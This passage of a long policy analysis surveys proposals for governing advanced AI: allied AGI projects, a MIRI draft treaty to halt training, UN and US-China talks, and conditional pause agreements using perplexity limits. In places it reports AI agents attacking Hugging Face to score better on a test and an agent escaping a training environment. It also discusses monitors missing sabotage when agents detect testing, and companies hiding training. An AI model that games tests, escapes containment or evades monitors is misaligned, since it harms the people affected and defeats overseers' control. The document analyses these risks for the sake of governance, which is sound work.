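The ranking on misuse is doubtful because it assumes the partnership would have "several decision-makers", but Belfield later predicts that allies would probably have no votes and that the US government would make the final decisions. Allies could complain or leave, but leaving would achieve little once the United States has the model. Turkey was in a similar position in the F-35 program. It was a paying partner, but the United States expelled it in 2019 for buying a Russian air defense system. The United States had a good security reason, but Turkey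 had no way to contest the decision.

### Concentrated power and shared secrets

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI improves itself quickly enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. On that assumption, it favors a project run by several democracies over one run by a single democracy, because the others can resist if one government turns authoritarian. It also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. The lower figure supports choosing democracies, but it is still almost a third of people in the likely member countries.

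Forethought's earlier paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concluded, with great uncertainty, that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good. It argued that competing companies have the expertise to expose one another's misconduct and have to sell their best systems to keep up. A single project could keep those systems to itself and might ignore its formal limits once it was powerful enough.

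The two positions are compatible. If Western governments will merge their AI projects anyway, sharing control among several countries is clearly better than leaving it to one president, but that doesn't make merging them a good idea. Belfield replies that rising costs are already concentrating frontier AI in four or five companies. That's true, but going from four projects to one would remove the last independent competitors.

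More partners also give spies more places to steal the model from. Suppose each of nine countries has a 3% chance per year of letting a spy steal a complete copy. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 24%. If the key is split, a thief would need six parts, and the chance of six independent thefts in a year is less than one in ten million. But splitting the key mainly protects stored copies. The project has to unlock the weights to run the model, so a spy inside a working data center could steal them without the key.

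Strong security would also make hiring harder. Belfield describes government facilities where staff work in windowless rooms, leave their phones outside and answer questions about their finances and relatives. Abecassis and colleagues hope the project would attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of private companies. It could still offer public oversight, but it would probably have to be at least as secretive about its weights and methods as the companies those researchers left.

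### Catching up without speeding up the race

A latecomer can get close to the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which reached comparable though lower performance for less money, and Moonshot AI has since come close too. But money and chips are not enough. Abecassis and colleagues say Meta appears to have struggled partly because it had too few leading researchers. A public project spread over several countries could easily have the same problem. Splitting the computing across separate sites also slows training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way.

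The recent acceleration makes catching up even harder. If frontier AI improves at twice its old pace, a partnership that needs two years to build its first model will have to make as much progress as used to take four years. This may be possible, because imitation is faster than discovery. But if the leading developers use unreleased models to design their next ones, outsiders can copy only the public versions.

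A joint project could also speed up the race. Bengio's laboratories would have to push AI forward to stay ahead of rogue systems, and a middle-power partnership would add another competitor. Abecassis and colleagues reply that a responsible project could attract scarce researchers and so pressure companies to behave better. But a project that starts behind would be under strong pressure to hurry, and governments that had spent billions on it would want results.

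Forethought accepts that its proposed project would speed up AI development, since it would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise. The proposal's author would gladly accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for more control over when development stops and starts. A single project with a long lead could pause for a few months at the most dangerous stage, while competing companies might not dare to.

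This is a reasonable trade if the lead is real and someone uses it. China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the weights, as Forethought warned in a 2024 study. It would also be awkward to stop a project that was funded on the promise of beating China.

Including allies might calm China somewhat. Belfield argues that a rival would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because it would be hard to persuade several governments to join an attack in secret. This argument is less convincing if the US government makes the decisions and controls the computers.

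### Why the United States would share control

The United States needs its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Allies can also offer money, researchers and electricity. Forethought suggests that the allies form a group before negotiating with Washington, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. They could threaten to withhold equipment, close their markets or build their own AGI. The middle-power partnership could therefore be a useful bargaining threat even if it never reached the frontier.

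Carrying out such threats would be painful. Belfield points out that East Asian allies rely on the United States to defend them against China. Forethought thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, since the United States would keep most of the power and so give up little. But letting other countries hold a kill switch is a large concession.

According to Forethought, American leaders who expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did will like the idea of sharing the costs, but will see little need for something as unusual as a joint project. Leaders who expect a sudden leap to superintelligence may give up far more for security and allied support. Forethought thinks a joint project is more likely in the second case, but considers that case less likely than the first. Leaders who expect such a leap will also have the most to gain by keeping the technology for themselves.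 The current administration's handling of access to American models does not suggest that it wants partners with vetoes.

### What has to be in place before AGI

| Proposal | Needed before AGI | Why joining later would be worth less |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio's laboratories | Several laboratories with comparable AI and rules for sharing it | A rogue AI could act before the defenders have an equal |
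| The middle-power partnership | Funding, staff, chips and electricity | Costs rise, and the leaders' AI speeds up their own research |
| Forethought's project | A signed treaty, voting rules, split keys and kill switches | The United States no longer needs its partners' help |
| Belfield's partnership | Advance orders for chips and a successful pilot | Allies have less to offer in return for access |

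Abecassis and colleagues argue that starting early makes sense whether or not AI progress continues. If it stalls, members will still have useful data centers and trained staff, and if it continues, they will have a place at the frontier. This is right about the early stages, which cost little, but a $20 billion cluster that fell two years behind would be hard to justify by the training it gave staff.

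Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to establish, and even Intelsat took two years to get from an American law to an interim agreement. A project that also took two years would start in late 2028, later than the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers. Forethought more modestly hopes that a detailed plan will be ready if an event suddenly changes political opinion.

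The allies could agree among themselves on what to demand and what to offer, without waiting for such an event or for American consent. Their strongest leverage is their place in the chip industry, but Forethought notes that this leverage may lose its value once the United States owns enough chips to build AGI. Even if the Netherlands then refused to sell any more chipmaking machines, the chips already in American data centers would keep working.

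## Agreements that include China

An agreement with China as a founding member might stop a Chinese company from building superintelligence on its own, which a joint laboratory of democracies could not do. The most detailed proposal for such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades.

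### A halt led by the United States and China

The draft treaty limits how many computing operations anyone may use to train a model.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developers must disclose code and data beforehand and get approval |
| Over 10^24 | Not allowed, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
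| Over 10^23 of further training on a model older than the treaty | Not allowed |

The upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's draft treaty. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the limit to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but developers cannot reliably predict that before training it. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that were already over the limit in mid-2025.

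Enforcement would depend on monitoring AI chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sites open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so a secret run of 10^24 operations on a cluster that size would take nearly two years. Intelligence agencies would look for larger hidden clusters by tracking chip sales and electricity use and by investigating tips from whistleblowers.

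These limits would soon stop working if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 operations, which would need no approval, could match what a run of 10^24 achieves today. They would therefore also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. They think at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for inspectors to interview. The research ban is probably the hardest part to verify, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm at home, without the power and cooling that make a large chip cluster easier to detect.

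An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would act only when both agreed. A technical body would track chips and keep a list of approved training methods. Its director could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries accepted it. Medium-sized training runs would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site.

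A double veto suits a halt fairly well, because the limits stay in place if the two countries disagree, but it doesn't suit surprise inspections. The council has to approve them, which seems to let either country block one on its own soil. Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. With only two members, a yearly quota of inspections that neither could refuse would work better, like the quotas in the START nuclear treaty.

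A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but would first have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, force against anyone who tried to build superintelligence.

### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues admit that the halt would deprive people of useful AI, end the American lead, and hurt industry and financial markets. Inspections might expose secrets. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit on unmonitored chips, so universities and fairly small companies would have to move their machines too.

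They also admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They answer that without a halt, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would be a far greater concentration of power. That is a good answer if superintelligence is close and controllable, but if it is decades away, governments would get the new powers long before anyone faced that danger.

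Scher and colleagues accept all these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. How much of that risk a halt would remove depends on how long it lasted and what people did with the time. Scher and colleagues would lift the halt only after researchers had built a several-year record of solving problems in making AI do what people intend.

The draft is also already dated. Scher and colleagues thought its limits would have been enough if governments had adopted them in 2025. They wanted to stop development before AI could automate AI research, and warned that once it could, governments would have to restrict how people used models as well as how they trained them. If METR is right that AI already accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, the world may be close to that point. A version for 2027 would need rules on using existing models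 for AI research, and inspectors would have to check much more closely how data centers were used.

The authors suggest one way to reach the full treaty in five stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals.
2. Officials set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems each year, and warn each other before large training runs.
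3. The two countries negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Members work on the problems they must solve before anyone can build superintelligence safely.

START took nine years of on-and-off negotiation, and at that pace an AI treaty would be finished in late 2035. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a more hopeful precedent. Five countries, including Japan, negotiated it in under three months and agreed to scrap dozens of warships. They were included because they had the largest navies. But in 1934 Japan announced that it would withdraw.

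### Why membership would follow capability

Scher and colleagues would choose an agreement's members by their AI capability, because a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused, they would gain perhaps two years before someone else caught up, so the rest of the world would have to pause too. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once the United States and China have, either for security and access to AI or to avoid sanctions.

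Figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI, reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), support this choice of founders. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Together they have about 90%, whereas all the world's democracies combined would have at most about 85%.

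MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan to a wartime alliance between rivals. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, China's Communists and Nationalists suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. MIRI also points out that such alliances can bear enormous costs. At its peak, the Second World War took more than 40% of American economic output. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep nuclear weapons, the plan would require even its founders to give up superintelligence.

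A defensive pact like NATO tries to deter an attack. MIRI thinks deterrence would fail to prevent a race to superintelligence, because some leaders will always believe they can win it safely. It therefore thinks the members of an agreement would have to make superintelligence impossible for anyone to build.

The wartime alliance with Stalin against Hitler is an imperfect precedent for an agreement with China on superintelligence. Stalin had a pact with Hitler until Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and a government that waited for an equally clear sign of danger from a superintelligence would be too late. The Allies could also see whether the others were fighting, while a government could secretly keep training AI and still appear to comply. And unlike an invading army, superintelligence attracts people, because whoever controls it could gain wealth and power. MIRI concedes that the threat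 may not look clear or external, but expects it to become clearer as AI improves.

### The United Nations bodies

The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in 2025. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members from all five UN regions and is co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report, presented in July 2026, found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence. This restraint is useful because Washington and Beijing are more likely to accept facts from a panel like this than from each other.

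The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought together all 193 UN member states in Geneva on July 6–7. It cannot make binding rules, and its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations beforehand, governments' top priority was help with building AI capacity, while most other groups ranked safety first. A treaty open to every state might therefore deal mostly with sharing AI, at least until governments are more afraid of the technology.

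Leaders sounded more worried at the UN in September. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) summarizes the week for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to halt the most dangerous AI development. The scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls.

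Aguirre wants every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt recursive self-improvement and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A country can pass such laws without waiting for the UN. For most countries, though, only barring foreign companies would affect a frontier laboratory, and only if the market were large enough to matter to the laboratory.

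On November 23, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Only one session of the Global Dialogue falls before that deadline, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. By then, governments might be able to agree on a short framework that names common dangers and sets up an office to receive incident reports, but almost certainly not on independent inspectors with access to American and Chinese laboratories.

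### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to establish it. Experts in a discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues noted that its members included no Western countries and few African ones, and thought it offered more show than commitment.

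Shortly before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed organization with 14 other AI agreements and bodies. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They scored each one's priorities by adding its emphasis on national sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. They also gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

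| Body | Who may join | Priorities score | Structure (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | States with shared values | −1.5 | 3 |
| Council of Europe treaty | States with shared values | −1.5 | 4 |

The score for priorities is crude, because a body that stressed both safety and development would get the same score as one that ignored both. WAICO's score also comes from broad founding statements, while some other bodies' scores come from negotiated legal texts. Still, Guey and colleagues identify a real difference, because WAICO was the only established body that was open to any state, had no test of political values and put development first.

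WAICO's powers were mostly undecided when Guey and colleagues wrote about it. It had a name, a host city and a purpose, but no settled funding or voting rules, and no authority to inspect laboratories or stop training runs. It is separate from the UN, although both work on spreading AI to poorer countries. Guey and colleagues see it as an example of dissatisfied states founding a new institution to compete with the existing ones.

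The case for WAICO is stronger than its structure suggests. Görgen, an adviser to Brazil's development ministry, argues in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026) that institutions created only by Washington and its allies will manage the change AI brings for their own members and leave everyone else with the consequences. A country that lost access to American models in June also has good reason to want a second supplier. But even if WAICO succeeded, it would do little about superintelligence, because it includes only one of the two leading AI countries and its main purpose is to spread AI.

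### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Direct talks between the United States and China have moved faster than multilateral talks. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls its AI dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for all AI. It also reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to the term. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), refers only to an AI dialogue. So the name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense.

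If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick call through the incident channel could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz notes that the two sides have not made clear which incidents would count or what they would tell each other. They could start with any AI system that gets into the other country's banks, hospitals or power grid without permission.

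Trump and Xi agreed at their summit to set up an AI safety channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reports that by late October, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' next meeting.

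That meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The new commitment is much broader than a similar one the two countries made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). As described, the commitment could be met by giving a person ten seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by AI.

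Accounts of the rest of the meeting differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on minimum AI safeguards. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. Both accounts could be right if the safeguards are voluntary, but voluntary safeguards would be much weaker than the limits Scher and colleagues want.

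Even so, the two governments have begun parts of the first two stages in the MIRI draft. Their leaders have reached an understanding on military AI, and the governments have agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The next steps would be much harder, because each side would have to tell the other about its data centers and give warning before large training runs.

### A pact without trust

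Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who once chaired the Financial Action Task Force's risk group, thinks the United States and China can make a useful deal on AI without trusting each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two countries will not soon agree on privacy, censorship or military AI, but that neither gains from an AI system that escapes control or helps someone make a biological weapon.

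Wagman would have the governments agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a speed limit for AI. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does itself, more skillful attempts to manipulate safety tests, or unusual growth in computing. If they showed that a dangerous ability was arriving faster than safeguards, developers would have to slow or pause particular kinds of work. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible and would aim to make cheating risky enough that complying is the better choice.

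In a simple model, a country that cheats on an agreement gains G if it goes undetected and loses P if it is caught. It can expect to gain from cheating only if the chance of detection is below G ÷ (G + P).

| Gain from undetected cheating (G) | Penalty if detected (P) | Detection rate needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 300 | 25% |
| 900 | 300 | 75% |

Moderate inspections can therefore work if the penalty is heavy and the gain from cheating is not too large. The last row is difficult because a leader who expects superintelligence to decide who dominates the world will put G very high, and no plausible penalty will match it. But a leader who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone has nothing to gain from cheating and hardly needs inspecting. Even a pact that doesn't rely on trust therefore needs both governments to believe in roughly the same danger,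 and disagreement about that danger matters at least as much as the methods of verification.

The two countries would also have to settle who pauses. If only the country that reaches a warning sign has to stop, the leader stops first and the other country catches up. If both stop, the leader keeps its lead, which China has reason to resist while it is behind. A joint pause limited to automated AI research might be easier to accept, because the country that is behind would give up less of its current work. Such a pause would be easier still to accept if it were agreed before either country depended on that research. The first of Wagman's warning signs may already have appeared at Anthropic.

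### Democracies first or everyone first

The best argument for starting with democracies is that they can write standards quickly and let China join later, as the Basel Committee did with banking rules. This could work for safety tests, since a Chinese company that wants foreign customers would have a reason to pass a test that is widely accepted. It would work less well for limits on training, because China is unlikely to accept limits it had no part in writing.

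A closed group might also push other countries into rival camps. Several experts in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize thought Pax Silica and WAICO together might do this. The camps are still loose, though. More than half the world's countries have joined neither, and the United States and China have kept talking.

Including every country from the start avoids that problem and covers everywhere dangerous AI might appear, but it tends to lead to meetings first and rules later. The experts doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model.

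The harm an autocracy's veto would do depends on the subject. Requiring China's consent would ruin an agreement on surveillance or free speech, so democracies should write those rules themselves. It would do much less harm to a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, because the two sides want nearly the same thing. Excluding China from that ban would leave out many of the developers it most needs to cover.

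Starting with the United States and China, as Scher and colleagues propose, is faster than inviting every country and covers more of the risk than inviting only democracies. But the other 191 UN members would have even less say than countries that join Amodei's coalition late. They could suggest amendments, which the American and Chinese governments could adopt or reject without a wider vote. Japan or India might reasonably refuse to send its chips to monitored sites on those terms. The draft allows the council to add members. Giving a few seats to other countries with important chip factories or data centers would help, though each new veto would slow decisions.

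Governments can begin one approach before finishing another. The United States tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance, but the two leaders still reached their understanding on military AI. The dispute over chips remains open, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but modest agreements can probably survive it.

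A halt to training would be harder to combine with chip controls, because inspectors would need a complete list of each country's chips. A Chinese company with smuggled chips has good reason to hide them while the controls are in force. The United States would probably have to offer an amnesty for those chips before it could count them.

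## Preparing the means to slow AI development

A worldwide halt to AI training would need inspectors and methods that mostly do not exist yet. Governments and companies could prepare both now, agree on the conditions that would make them slow down, and delay the slowdown until those conditions are met. Many people at the leading AI companies favor this middle course between slowing down now and waiting.

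### What the companies have asked for and promised

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. It wanted a pause that others could verify. Without verification, a company cannot tell whether its rivals have stopped, so it has little reason to stop itself.

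On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei and his Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatories, including Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, as Willison notes.

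The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, but a chief scientist's signature does not commit the company. On the day Zhao signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values".

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". OpenAI has paused twice. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced it to pause training, and the company says it paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. Pausing gave OpenAI time to fix its own systems, but it did not slow Anthropic or Google. The signatories wanted help slowing development across companies, which no company can do alone.

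In September Amodei published his plan for slowing down in stages, and the leaders of OpenAI and other companies made commitments of their own. Experts assessed the plan and commitments in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Anthropic promised to give evaluators from several independent organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents, and monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the three things they would monitor.

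These measurements would help outsiders follow what is happening, but Anthropic has not said what results would make it slow down. Getting every company to agree on that is harder still. Altman described to OpenAI's employees three proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how difficult such an agreement is.

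### How a conditional agreement would work

In a conditional agreement, companies or governments promise to slow AI development if a specified event occurs. The agreement needs a measurable trigger, an agreed response, a way to check compliance and a rule for resuming development.

Suppose Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI agree to act once AI leads half of the AI research at any of them. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If the share keeps rising by about four percentage points a month, it will reach half in February 2027. The agreement could then work like this:

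1. Evaluators inside each company estimate the share every month by the same method. They find 51% at one company in February and 55% in March. The agreement requires two high readings in a row, so the trigger takes effect in March.
2. Within a week, all three companies stop training more capable models and stop letting AI agents design training methods. They go on selling their existing models and fixing flaws in them.
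3. The evaluators compare records of what every chip was doing with the companies' electricity use, and interview staff in private.
4. To resume, a company has to show that it can oversee its agents. The evaluators plant 300 acts of sabotage in the agents' work, and the company's monitoring system has to catch them all. If the system really missed 1% of such acts, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing.

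A company could keep its reported share below half by having a person approve every plan that an AI drew up. Anthropic's estimate also relies on ratings from its own models, so another company's 26% might not be comparable. The evaluators would need to settle how to measure the share before any company neared the trigger, while none yet knew which method would favor it.

The test for resuming also has a weakness, because a monitor that catches planted sabotage may miss real sabotage, especially if the agents can tell when someone is testing them. But without an agreed test, the pause would probably end when the companies lost patience, or continue long after they had solved the problem.

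### Perplexity as a yardstick

On November 22, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed common limits on AI development. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed raising the limits as safety methods improve and requiring proof of sufficient safeguards before anyone passes each one. OpenAI's leaders favor defining the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

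A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4, meaning it was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

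OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity on its internal computer code. The right-hand column is based on the assumption that these are natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began producing mathematical breakthroughs | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

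Progress on this measure has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Getting from 0.76 to the range in the last row would have taken roughly three years at the old rate, but takes five or six months at the new one. OpenAI published scores for only 13 models, so the recent trend is based on very few. Still, if companies want their first limit at 0.70, they probably have only months to agree on it.

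So far they have nothing to sign. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair description of the current text. But OpenAI gave its competitors useful information by publishing its scores, and others can now argue over a specific number.

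A perplexity limit would also catch much of the progress that comes from using compute more efficiently, which the compute limits in the MIRI draft would miss. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that such efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4 with a graph of how Anthropic's own scores have changed over time. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using perplexity alone as the basis for a limit. It covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks and learns from how well it scores. Kaplan gave these examples from OpenAI, with a capability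 score that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Anthropic saw the same pattern on a smaller scale in three versions of Claude Sonnet, which had nearly identical perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140.

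Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A model that learns from its scores may learn to get high ones in ways nobody wanted, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to do better on a test.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed since 2025, so even a successful limit might only bring back the pace of 2025, though that would still be worthwhile.

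Comparing companies is also difficult, though this problem is easier to fix. Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). If two models each give the correct next word a probability of 1/4, a model that treats the word as a single token has a perplexity of 4. A model that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, has a perplexity of 2, even though it predicted the word no better. Companies could avoid this by measuring perplexity per character and testing every model on the same text. Each company currently uses its own code, so outsiders can compare only how fast the scores change, according to Kaplan.

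Kaplan would track overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This seems better than relying on perplexity alone, because a company that hides progress on one measure is likely to reveal it on another. But using more measures also produces more false alarms. If each of three measures has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 27%.

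### Whether anyone could detect hidden training

A company could fake its perplexity score. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would easily spot this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the company's training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out any abilities the company has hidden.

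A company could also train a second model in secret. Suppose it owns a million Nvidia H100 chips, and its records account for the use of all but 3% of them. Running at 40% of full speed, the other 30,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about ten days. They would need more than two and a half years to perform 10^27, the limit in Forethought's draft treaty. So fairly rough records would expose a secret attempt to train a much larger model, but not a short run of reinforcement learning on an existing one.

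Research is even easier to hide, and a perplexity limit would not forbid it. Companies could keep discovering better training methods during a pause and use them all at once when it ended. Spies could also steal these methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining as well. They also think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into AI that surpasses human researchers. Still, they support even a simple perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain some time and companies could improve the standard later.

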